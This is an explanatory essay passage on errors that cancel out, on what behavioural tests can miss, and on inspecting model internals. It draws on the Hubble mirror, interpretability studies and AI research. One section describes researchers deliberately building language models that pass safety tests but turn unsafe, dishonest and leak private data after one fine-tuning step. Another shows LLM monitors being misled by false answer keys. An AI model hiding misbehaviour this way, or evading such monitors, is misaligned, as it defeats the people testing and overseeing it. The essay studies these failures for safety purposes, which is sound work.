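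A tiny network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. Its output equals its input if both weights are 1, and also if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Suppose both versions are trained on a single example, in which an input of 1 should give 2. The usual method, *gradient descent*, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the error, which depends on the size of the other weight. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the measure, both weights in the first network become 1.1, so its output rises from 1 to 1.21. In the second network, w₁ becomes 10.01 and w₂ rises from 0.1 to 1.1, so the output rises from 1 to about 11.

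Larger networks have matrices in place of single weights. If two neighbouring layers compute W₂W₁x, we can replace W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The output stays the same, since

W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x.

This is the change of coordinates that left Kalman's systems with the same behaviour, but here the system goes on learning. Suppose the network has a single number as output and an error of e on a training example x. One gradient step of size η changes its output for another input x₀ by

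−ηe[(W₁x)·(W₁x₀) + |W₂|²(x·x₀)],

plus a term in η² that doesn't depend on A. After the replacement, AW₁ takes the place of W₁ and W₂A⁻¹ takes the place of W₂. The output contains their product, so A and A⁻¹ cancel. In the expression above they appear in separate terms and usually don't. The first term measures how similar the two inputs are inside the network, and a suitable A can stretch the internal states so that two dissimilar inputs become much more alike. Correcting the answer to one question then changes the answer to the other. (If A only rotates the internal states, the update has the same effect as before.)

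Learning therefore also uses the internal state. The A⁻¹ in the second layer corrects the output for A, but not the learning.

Bakman and colleagues prove two theorems about this. They start with a set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for help building a bomb and an answer with instructions. A model is *statically aligned* if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is *robustly aligned* for a set of training examples if it still produces none after one gradient step of any size on those examples.

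According to the first theorem, static alignment doesn't guarantee robust alignment for any non-empty sets of forbidden pairs and training examples. No behavioural test can certify robust alignment either, even with unlimited questions. The proof takes a robust model and constructs another that has the same outputs but produces a forbidden answer after one step. The theorem therefore shows that a robust model can have a fragile counterpart, not that every aligned model is fragile.

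The second theorem concerns how much bad behaviour can stay hidden. Bakman and colleagues measure this by counting the forbidden pairs that appear after the step. Static alignment sets no upper limit on this count, which can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters in the network. A wider network gives more freedom in choosing A, so a single step can change more answers at once.

Both theorems need mild conditions. For instance, the model must still have some error on the training examples, since otherwise the step changes nothing. The detailed proof also assumes squared error and updates to only the last two layers, though Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other measures of error.

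They then tested two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, each in its ordinary form and in versions deliberately built to be fragile. They gave each model one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and tested safety, honesty and privacy. One test, AdvBench, has about 500 harmful requests, and another model judged whether each response was safe. The privacy test used questions about fictitious authors whose details the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives the results for Llama. Higher scores are better for safety and honesty, while lower scores are better for the leak of private details.

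| Test | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, AdvBench | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.085 |
| Safety, Aegis2.0 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.543 |
| Safety, HarmfulQA | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.427 |
| Honesty, TriviaQA | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 0.062 |
| Honesty, Natural Questions | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.469 | 0.134 |
| Leak of private details | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

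The step hardly changed the ordinary model. The fragile versions had scored almost as well before it, but afterwards they gave unsafe responses to most of the AdvBench requests, answered few trivia questions correctly and revealed all the private details. Mistral showed the same pattern. Its fragile version fell from 0.948 to 0.044 on AdvBench, while the ordinary version went from 0.852 to 0.809.

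The effect depended on the training data used in that step. With different examples from Alpaca, fragile Llama did about as badly. With Dolly, another collection of instructions, its AdvBench score fell to 0.223 and it again revealed all the private details, but its honesty hardly changed. With GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the AdvBench score was still 0.923 and no private details leaked, so a developer who fine-tuned these versions on mathematics for one step might not have noticed the problem.

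The size of the step also mattered. Bakman and colleagues built versions for a step ten times smaller, but these hid nothing. Fragile Llama scored only 0.54 on AdvBench before that step and 0.53 after it.

An experiment testing the second theorem measured how many random sequences Llama could conceal before a step and produce after it. The experiment varied the number of trainable parameters by changing the *rank* of a small add-on to the model. As the rank rose from 2 to 16, the number of hidden sequences grew roughly in proportion. This result fits the theorem, although it comes from one model and only four ranks.

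The experiments don't reproduce the exact cancellation in the theorems. The fragile models didn't use the A and A⁻¹ construction, so their outputs differed somewhat from the ordinary models' outputs even before the step. Bakman and colleagues accept that a thorough enough test might detect them, but reply that somebody could build a fragile model to pass any fixed set of test questions. That is a reasonable concern if the questions are public.

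A larger limitation is that the researchers deliberately created every fragile model in the study. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models, and they found no sign of this fragility in their unmodified models. In a post about the research, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, one of the researchers called the theorems existence results and thought such fragility was unlikely to arise naturally. Other studies have found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but this usually takes more than one step and needn't involve a cancelling pair.

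The way models learn also gives some reason to expect natural cases to be rare. Training consists of a very large number of gradient steps, and a model whose abilities collapsed after a typical step would do badly at the next one, so training tends to select against that kind of fragility. It protects much less when later examples are unlike earlier ones, or when training never measured the behaviour that changes.

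## What tests of behaviour can establish

A record of good behaviour can't rule out a cancelling pair, but it does support a claim about how often the system fails. Suppose the examiner watches the driver with swapped colours at 1,000 traffic lights, picked at random from the lights the driver will meet, and the driver gets every one right. If the driver's true failure rate were p, the chance of such a run would be

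(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If p is 0.3 per cent, the chance of passing the whole test is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher p. The examiner can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the driver fails at fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such lights. In general, n passes without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Passing does not prove that the driver is perfect, because a driver who gets one light in a thousand wrong has a 37 per cent chance of passing.

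The passes also have to be independent. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model look for flaws in each of 24 medical models three times. The three attempts on a model always gave the same result, so Liu and Yang counted the 72 attempts as 24 when calculating their margin of error. Similarly, if the examiner used 100 lights ten times each, and the driver always did the same thing at the same light, the bound would be 3 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent.

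The driver with sound eyes and the right rule would get exactly the same bound, so the bound gives no information about mechanism. It also doesn't apply to other kinds of input. A thousand tests with the next car less than 50 metres away would not detect a distance sensor that sticks at its 50-metre reading. The bound doesn't cover later versions either. The car with two faults would brake at 2 metres once a garage installed standard software, and the fragile language models that Bakman and colleagues built became unsafe after a single training step.

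When a system's use is fixed, a bound on how often it errs may be all anyone needs. Suppose a hospital pump delivers one drug at one rate, nobody can update its software, and the hospital replaces the whole unit when it wears out. The hospital wants to know how often the dose will be wrong. A test of behaviour measures this directly, while an inspection of the parts doesn't, because sound parts can work badly together. The test also catches any flaw that affects the dose often enough, including flaws nobody thought to look for. If two errors inside the pump cancel for as long as the hospital uses it, those errors don't harm patients.

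This argument is sound only as long as nobody changes the pump or its job. It also works only for failure rates high enough to test. The strictest level of the car-safety standard allows 10 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours. A manufacturer would need about 300 million hours, or some 34,000 years, of driving without such a failure to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone.

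### The Hubble mirror

Tests of behaviour rely on the examiner being able to recognise a failure. If the examiner's instrument has the same error as the thing it tests, the examiner can find no fault even when that thing has failed completely.

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990, and within two months its operators found that they couldn't focus it properly. It should have gathered 70 per cent of a star's light into a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the actual circle was seven times as wide. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traced the problem to the main mirror, which was too flat towards its edge, and then to the equipment used to test the mirror.

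Perkin-Elmer had made Hubble's 2.4-metre glass mirror by testing its surface with reflected light, polishing wherever the shape was wrong, and testing again. The correct shape is hard to test because it is not a sphere, so opticians use a *null corrector*, a set of lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped surface look spherical. They see straight stripes when the surface is right and bent stripes when it is wrong. Perkin-Elmer designed a new null corrector for Hubble with two small mirrors and a lens. The spacing had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre, but the lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place.

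The records were missing, so the investigators had to reconstruct how this happened. To set the spacing, a technician had to bounce light off the end of a metal rod, through a small hole in a cap. Some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken away beside the hole, and the light apparently bounced off the cap instead. This put the lens so far from its intended position that the adjusting screws couldn't reach, so somebody added spacers. When the investigators repeated the procedure with the original equipment, they found the mistake easy to make.

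The technicians then polished the mirror to match the faulty instrument. Let M be the mirror's departure from the correct shape and T the error in the shape that the instrument treated as correct. The instrument showed only the difference, M − T. The technicians polished until this difference was less than 0.014 of a wavelength of light, which was better than the contract required. But by then M and T were both about 0.4 of a wavelength. A final test in February 1982 used the same instrument and showed no error. In orbit there was no null corrector in front of the mirror, so nothing cancelled M.

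Perkin-Elmer already had the evidence to separate the two errors. Before each test of the mirror, technicians aligned the equipment with an inverse null corrector, a device that simulated the reflection from a perfect mirror. The stripes should have been straight, but they were bent because of T alone. The company also had an older type of null corrector, made only of lenses, which technicians used for early polishing and again to measure the curve at the centre of the finished mirror. The stripes were bent in this test too, this time because of M alone.

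The staff explained away both results, blaming the first on spacing errors inside the inverse null corrector and the second on the lower precision of the lens instrument. Lew Allen, who chaired the investigation, said senior staff had dismissed the data as the product of faulty test equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). They regarded the main instrument as "certified", although the investigators found no record of certification. Nobody had measured its spacings again after assembly, when the longest measuring rod no longer fitted. Some technical staff were deeply worried, but NASA found no sign that they had formally raised the matter outside their own division. The project was late and far over budget at the time.

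The two instruments disagreed by too much to justify simply trusting the more precise one, which is reasonable when the difference is slight. The inverse null corrector was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength and the lens instrument to 0.02. The inverse null corrector was too coarse to approve the final polish, but either instrument could detect an error of 0.4 of a wavelength. Managers made a similar mistake about testing the assembled telescope. They believed that only a test as precise as the mirror would be useful, and such a test would have cost about as much as the telescope's optics. A much cheaper, cruder test would have found this error. An advisory group had recommended simple checks for gross errors, but the project never seriously considered them.

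Making the main instrument more precise would not have helped, because it would still have measured M − T. The project needed a measurement that had not been used to shape the mirror.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key checks only the last line of a solution. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much this check can miss. They had three language models answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, in numbered steps. For each of the 237 solutions, they recorded whether the final answer was right and where the first false step came, if there was one.

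The answer was wrong in 83 solutions and right in 154. Of those 154, 24 (about one in six) contained a false step.

Most of these errors had little effect. Eight were in attempts the model abandoned or were mistakes it later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were arithmetic or algebra slips too small to change the conclusion. The argument for the right answer failed in only two of the 237 solutions.

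One of those two questions was how many of a set of values, called eigenvalues, lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. Two of them are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the model's count was still correct. The other question was whether the resonance frequency of a violin falls when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued from the vibration's amplitude instead of its frequency.

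These cases look more like luck than cancellation. If the first question had set the limit at 11.8, only one of the two values would have fallen below it, and a model that treated them as identical would have miscounted by including both or neither. Distortions that really cancelled would still have produced the right answer. Two cases are also far too few to estimate how often this happens, and Yeadon and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

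The study's main experiment tested whether other language models could find the errors. Eight models acted as monitors, first without the correct answer and then with it. The study measured their *recall*, the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flags. Seeing the correct answer raised average recall by 0.299 on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, recall changed by −0.083, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.196 to +0.030. The monitors showed no sign of improvement on these solutions, but the interval includes zero, so the result does not establish that they got worse.

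The overall scores can mislead. A program that flagged a solution whenever its final answer differed from the key, without checking the reasoning, would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions, or 78 per cent, and never flag a sound one. Its score would be the average of 78 and 100 per cent, or about 0.89, while the monitors that had the key averaged 0.80. Yet the program would miss all 24 faulty solutions that can be caught only by reading the argument.

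Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors a false key. When this key matched a solution's wrong answer, the flagging rate was 0.659 lower than with the true key and 0.389 lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a monitor without a key had correctly identified the false step. The monitors passed the solution as sound in 98 of these cases when given the matching false key, compared with 2 when given the true key. When the false key contradicted a sound solution, the flagging rate rose by 0.580, and in most of the newly flagged cases the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the argument.

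Like the staff at Perkin-Elmer, the monitors gave up correct observations because they conflicted with a trusted standard. Bad answer keys also occur outside experiments. Of 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a published answer that they judged wrong or physically defective. If a model's answer contains the same mistake as the key, a test that relies on the key will mark it correct.

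The figure of 24 is uncertain, because finding the first false step is hard for people too. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The physicists and the models agreed on 96 per cent of final answers but on only 79 per cent of judgements about whether a solution contained an error. When both named a false step, they chose the same one about half the time. The lead author settled the disputes, including 16 of the 24 cases. The labellers also knew the correct answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers.

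Even perfect labels would cover only the steps the models wrote, which needn't match the computation that produced the answer. A model could write a flawless derivation after reaching the answer in some other way.

### Audits by question and answer

How much outsiders can learn from behaviour alone also matters in the dispute over who may see the inside of an AI system. When Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside auditors of the leading models could mostly only send inputs and read outputs. The paper argues that there are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those tests alone.

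Their objection most relevant to cancelling errors is that auditors who can only ask questions can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks a model's harmful answers, for instance, an auditor can't tell how the model would behave without it.

An experiment by Liu and Yang provides some strong evidence for the other side. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict which patients would die or end up dependent on others. They then made 24 altered copies, each with one flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. Others treated a known danger sign as protective, or made predictions that jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, examined all 32 models without knowing which ones had flaws. It could only enter invented patients and read the predictions.

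It found the flaw in 23 of the 24 altered models, succeeding in 69 of 72 attempts. One of the flaws it found affected only 1 per cent of patients. Testing patients at random would seldom reveal such a flaw, but an auditor who can choose the inputs can search for it. The flaw it missed affected 18 per cent of patients, but was the weakest of the reversed danger signs.

The audits also produced many doubtful reports. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the check required. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model. On the unaltered models, 21 of 24 attempts listed at least one problem. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the instructions named the three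 types of problem to look for. A program written for those types found all 24 flaws.

However, every planted flaw was visible in behaviour by design. The researchers added each one to the model's output, so it changed the predictions for some patients. They could have planted a cancelling pair instead. Suppose a sound model adds 0.05 to a patient's risk score for each year of age. A flawed copy records age backwards, as 100 minus the patient's age, and adds

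5 − 0.05 × (100 − age) = 0.05 × age.

The two models give every patient the same score, so comparing their scores on any invented patients could not tell them apart. If a hospital later used the flawed copy's recorded age to find patients over 80, it would get those under 20.

The experiment therefore weakens the objection that auditors can't find rare faults by asking questions, at least for models with 25 well-defined inputs. It does not affect the objection about separate parts.

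### Looking for a task without the correction

If the correction covers every input and every process that uses the distorted perception, no test of behaviour will find the distortion or its correction. Most real corrections are less complete, so a tester can look for a task in which the distortion matters but the correction is missing.

Asking for a second kind of response often reveals the hidden error, as it did when Anstis's volunteer drew a square from memory instead of copying one. This test misses a driver who has corrected both their braking and their colour naming, and a mismatch between responses can be ambiguous. Someone who brakes at a red light but calls it green might see colours normally and know the right rule, but confuse the colour words. A further task, such as choosing tomatoes, helps show whether the fault is in perception.

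Two distortions that cancel within the range of inputs on which somebody tuned the system can stop cancelling outside it. Suppose an engineer adjusted the braking rule on a mild day, and the wrong resistor behaves differently in frost, so that the sensor reports 2.5x + 1 instead of 2x + 1. The car still brakes when the reading falls below 11, but that now happens at 4 metres instead of 5. A tester who knows how the correction came about will have a better idea of which conditions to test. But sound systems also fail outside their intended range. The correct resistor might have drifted in the frost too, so a failure there doesn't prove that the car had a cancelling pair.

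A tester can also use an independent instrument, or swap instruments between systems. NASA had paid the Eastman Kodak Company to make a spare mirror for Hubble, and Kodak used its own methods and null correctors. Nobody tested either company's mirror with the other's instruments, but the results are easy to predict.

| | Perkin-Elmer's instrument | Kodak's instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Perkin-Elmer's mirror | Looks right | Would look wrong |
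| Kodak's mirror | Would look wrong | Looks right |

The swap would have exposed the mismatch at once, but not which company was at fault, because the table would look the same if Kodak had made the mistake. Kodak's result deserved more trust because its mirror matched two null correctors of different types, which were unlikely to share an error. Agreement between two instruments with a common cause of error, like the paired temperature sensors in ISO's example, would not have justified that trust.

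### A good fit and a bad decision

Some systems fail only when they are used for a new task. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) simulated a chemical plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. They trained neural networks to predict the concentrations of the chemicals leaving the reactor. In one version, the networks supplied only the speeds of the two reactions, and the rest of the model came from known physical laws. In the other, a network learned the reactor's whole behaviour from data.

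The first version predicted new concentrations with an error of about 2 per cent of the average. The researchers trained it twenty times from different random starting points, and the predictions were so alike that the differences barely showed on a graph. Because the plant was simulated, they could also check the true reaction speeds, which no plant operator would see, and they found that the networks had got these wrong.

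The researchers then used the models to choose the most profitable feed rates, recycling rate and temperature. The simulated plant has a single best combination, but the models had many false ones, the "phantom optima" of the title. When applied to the plant, the settings from the worst model of the first type lost just over 30 per cent of the possible profit, and those from the worst of the second type lost more than half. All the settings lay within the range of the training data, so the losses did not come from using the models outside that range.

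A small error in prediction can cause a large error in choice because an optimiser depends on how profit changes from one setting to the next. Suppose the true profit at setting x is 100 − x², which is highest at x = 0, and a model adds a small ripple:

100 − x² + 0.5 sin(20x).

The model is never wrong by more than 0.5, but the ripple is steep enough to create false peaks. A search that starts at x = 4 and keeps climbing will stop at about x = 3.8, where the true profit is only about 86.

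Two control experiments showed that the data were good enough. A model with the correct formulas for the reaction speeds lost at most 1.3 per cent of the profit. Networks trained directly on the speeds, instead of the concentrations, lost almost nothing. But when the researchers trained those networks further on concentrations, most drifted and lost profit again. A slower training rate reduced the drift.

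Dake and colleagues show that a model can pass the usual checks for one use and fail badly in another. The tester still has to think of the other use, and passing a test there doesn't show that the model will work in a third. Testing the other use on a real plant may also be too costly. The study doesn't show that the errors in the two speeds cancelled each other. Concentrations depend on both reactions and on the flow through the reactor, so different combinations of errors could have fitted the data almost equally well.

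### Several signals from one tank

Engineers who monitor machinery compare measurements with expected values and call the difference a *residual*. A residual of zero normally means that the machinery has no fault, but it can also occur when two faults cancel each other out.

A pump delivers 20 litres of water a minute to a tank. Meters measure the flow in and the flow out, and a sensor measures the water level. The balance residual is the actual rise in the water, in litres per minute, minus the rise expected from the two meters. If the tank leaks 2 litres a minute and the inflow meter reads 2 litres a minute too low, the residual is zero, because the leak removes exactly the amount of water that the meter misses.

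A second signal breaks the tie. The pump residual is the reading of the inflow meter minus the flow expected from the pump's speed.

| Condition of the tank | Balance residual | Pump residual |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 0 |
| Leak only | −2 | 0 |
| Low meter only | +2 | −2 |
| Leak and low meter | 0 | −2 |

With both signals, the four conditions give four different patterns, but an engineer can still misread the last one. An engineer who assumes that a zero means every part it covers is working will conclude that the tank and the meter are fine and that the pump is at fault.

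More faults can defeat more signals. Suppose the pump also delivers 2 litres a minute more than its speed suggests. The low meter then reads 20, as expected, so the pump residual is zero. The extra water replaces what leaks out, so the balance residual is zero as well. If we write a for the size of the leak, b for the shortfall in the meter and c for the pump's excess, the two residuals are

b − a and c − b,

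and both vanish whenever a = b = c. In general, if each residual is a weighted sum of the faults and there are more possible faults than residuals, some combination of faults will always stay hidden.

A third signal, such as leakage caught in a tray under the tank, would expose this combination. But each added signal requires another measurement point, and many of the useful points are inside the system, out of reach of an examiner who sees only inputs and outputs.

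## What inspecting the internals adds

An inspector who can open up a system can read its internal states, for instance by putting a meter on the wire between the car's distance sensor and its braking software. The inspector can also replace or disturb one stage while leaving the other unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly distinguishes analysing a neural network's internal states, which describes them in isolation, from explaining its behaviour, which requires tracing how the parts act on one another.

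### Breaking the pair from inside

The meter reads 21 when the next car is 10 metres away, which looks wrong only to someone who expects the reading to be in metres. Suppose the inspector unplugs the sensor and sends the braking software a reading of 8. A sound car would drive on because its braking threshold is 5, but the car with two faults would brake because its threshold is 11. This difference could not appear in traffic, because on the road each car's software receives readings only from its own sensor.

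In the earlier notation, the inspector replaces the perception stage's output with a state m. The sound response stage then produces r(m), and the distorted one produces r(φ⁻¹(m)). Nothing cancels φ⁻¹ here, because φ is applied in the perception stage, which the inspector has bypassed.

The replacement has to come from outside the system, though. The reading of 8 exposes the car's error because the inspector chose it assuming that readings are in metres. Researchers who study neural networks often instead record an internal state while the network processes one input, then insert it while the network processes another. Suppose a surgeon could copy the state that a green light produces in the driver with swapped colours, and insert it while the same driver faces a red light. The driver would go, but the same procedure would also make a driver with sound eyes and the right rule go. φ has already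 acted on the copied state, so the two distortions still cancel. Copying states within one system can show which state controls the behaviour, but not whether the colours are swapped.

### Wrong sums and right answers

Some language models write out their working before they give a final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a false sum at the start of this working. In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The false sum was 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there and calculated that 10 eggs were left and that Janet makes 20 dollars, but its final answer was 18 dollars, which is correct.

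The study tested three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the R1 models left the error in their working but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases. They corrected the error in their working in fewer than 6 per cent. On the harder MATH500 problems, they recovered silently in this way in 41 to 59 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B was more likely to correct the error openly, and recovered silently in about 20 per cent of the GSM8K cases.

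When no errors were inserted, fewer than 2 per cent of runs combined wrong working with a right answer. That figure exaggerates the contrast with inserted errors, because most runs without them contained no mistake to recover from. The 8-billion-parameter model made mistakes in its working in 17.5 per cent of ordinary GSM8K runs and still reached the right answer in 1.9 per cent of all runs, so it recovered about one time in nine. The larger models recovered about one time in fifteen and one in eleven. These rates are still far below those for inserted errors, perhaps because a model's own mistakes tend to be on steps it finds hard, whereas an inserted error can be on a step it finds easy, such as adding 3 and 4.

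Phan and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to public test questions, so the researchers wrote new questions with different names and numbers. The models might also have ignored the working and re-solved the problem from the question, so they hid the question, or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also tried ending the working straight after the false sum. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K cases in which each R1 model recovered silently.

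| Condition | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sum inserted | 55 | 77 | 74 |
| New names and numbers | 69 | 71 | 72 |
| Question hidden | 41 | 62 | 67 |
| Answer refers back to the working | 32 | 55 | 63 |
| Working ends after the false sum | 67 | 78 | 80 |

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the questions were new. With the question hidden, the model could not have solved the problem again from the question, but it could have redone the calculation from the working, which still contained the numbers. The working stated that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 more, and the final answer in that condition included the steps 3 + 4 = 7 and 16 − 7 = 9.

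This is active correction rather than a pair of errors that cancel. If the final stage had a fixed error that offset the inserted one, it would make the answer wrong whenever the working was sound. In ordinary GSM8K runs, the R1 models followed sound working with a wrong answer at most 0.7 per cent of the time. A fixed error that turned 20 into 18 also wouldn't repair the different mistakes in other questions. Only someone who stops reading at the end of the working would miss the correction, since the final answer about Janet's eggs shows the new sum.

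### What the probe detected

Phan and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity. For 1,000 questions, they paired an ordinary run with one that had recovered from an inserted error. Both runs ended in the right answer, so marking only the final answers would have shown no difference between them. The researchers averaged the activity over the words of the final answer and trained a *linear probe*, which classifies runs by a weighted sum of that activity. On new GSM8K questions, the best probe for each model ranked a random recovered run above a random ordinary one at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

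However, the recovered runs also had a false sum in their working, and the probe might have detected that instead of the recovery. To check, Phan and colleagues applied the probe to runs in which the model had failed to recover. It classed 64 to 68 per cent of these as recovered, compared with about 99 per cent of real recoveries. They regard the lower figure as close to the 50 per cent expected from a random classifier, and conclude that the probe detects recovery.

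That comparison seems too generous. The probe separated ordinary runs from recovered ones almost perfectly, so its classifications were not random. If it had detected only recovery, it should have classified most of the failed runs as ordinary. It probably responded partly to the false working.

A second probe, trained only on runs with inserted errors, provides better evidence. It ranked recovered runs above failed ones 89 to 99 per cent of the time on GSM8K. Even this probe may have detected a difference in the text, because a recovered answer contradicts the working above it, while a failed answer may repeat it.

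The researchers also intervened by adding the average difference in activity between recovered and ordinary runs to one layer of the model. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 per cent to nearly 90, and subtracting the same difference lowered it to just over 50. Adding the model's code for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect in tests of error detection. So the difference in activity influences recovery, even if the first probe also responded to something else. The gains on ordinary problems were small, and the addition sometimes made a model reject a sound solution.

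### When other parts make up the loss

Researchers often use *ablation*, disabling a part of a network to find out what it does. In a language model, each part adds its output to a running total, and the last step turns the total into a score for every possible next word. Suppose a part adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later parts make up the other 0.3. This *self-repair* can make an important part look unimportant.

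McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they disabled one of the middle layers that move information between words, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, even when they disabled only one *attention head*, one of the units that make up such a layer. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and it sometimes exceeded the original loss.

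Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to a routine step that divides the running total by its overall size. Disabling a part usually makes the total smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number and the remaining parts count for more. This repair doesn't require any part to detect the damage.

Other repairs seem to come from backup components. The smallest version of GPT-2 can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of this answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that disabling all three reduces the correct name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. An inspector who disabled one head at a time could badly underestimate the importance of both groups.

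Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part while the main parts are working. The two can match in their activity, in how sensitive the output is to them and in the effect of disabling them. So the researchers measured the effect of disabling each head twice, with and without the three main heads working, and looked for heads whose effect grew when the main heads were off. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead disabled other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups they had found were specific to the three main heads.

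Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation closer to a cancelling pair. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score and a later part always subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first part adds, so the score is 6. If we disable the first part, the later part has nothing to subtract and the score falls to 0. The later part has followed the same rule throughout, but because the score falls by 6 instead of 10, it looks as if something had repaired the other 4. Ahmad and colleagues call a part that acts like the later one a *counterweight*.

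To tell a counterweight from a backup that switches on, they varied the signal in steps instead of just removing it. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. They write a later part's contribution to the model's answer as

E = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the first part's signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and "own" is what the later part contributes when the signal is absent. A negative γ marks a counterweight.

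They tested this on four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to those neurons, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights.

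Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation of self-repair, but their evidence is narrower. They chose the 81 parts because of their links to words for truth and falsity, the straight line fails once the signal goes far beyond a full reversal, and three of the ten heads in the name task didn't fit. Some models may contain both counterweights and dormant backups. A counterweight also isn't necessarily an error, because training may have produced a strong push and a partial brake that together give a suitable score.

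### One network, many explanations

Even when an inspector finds a mechanism that explains a network's behaviour, others may explain it equally well. For example, a network that computes the function XOR should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

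In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively for *circuits*, or subsets of a network that reproduce its behaviour. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own and, for each circuit, an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations.

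The researchers also started with a procedure and searched for neurons that carried it out. They counted a match only if inserting a state from another input changed the network's output in the same way as it changed the procedure's. Two different procedures passed this test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network.

These totals exclude interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, a difference like the one between the sound driver and the driver with swapped colours. The remaining interpretations disagree about which operations the network performs or where it performs them. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one.

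When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. These networks were tiny, and the results may not hold for language models. But the researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

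Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Someone looking for two errors that cancel has more reason to want a unique explanation, because one explanation of the network might include both errors while another includes neither.

### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

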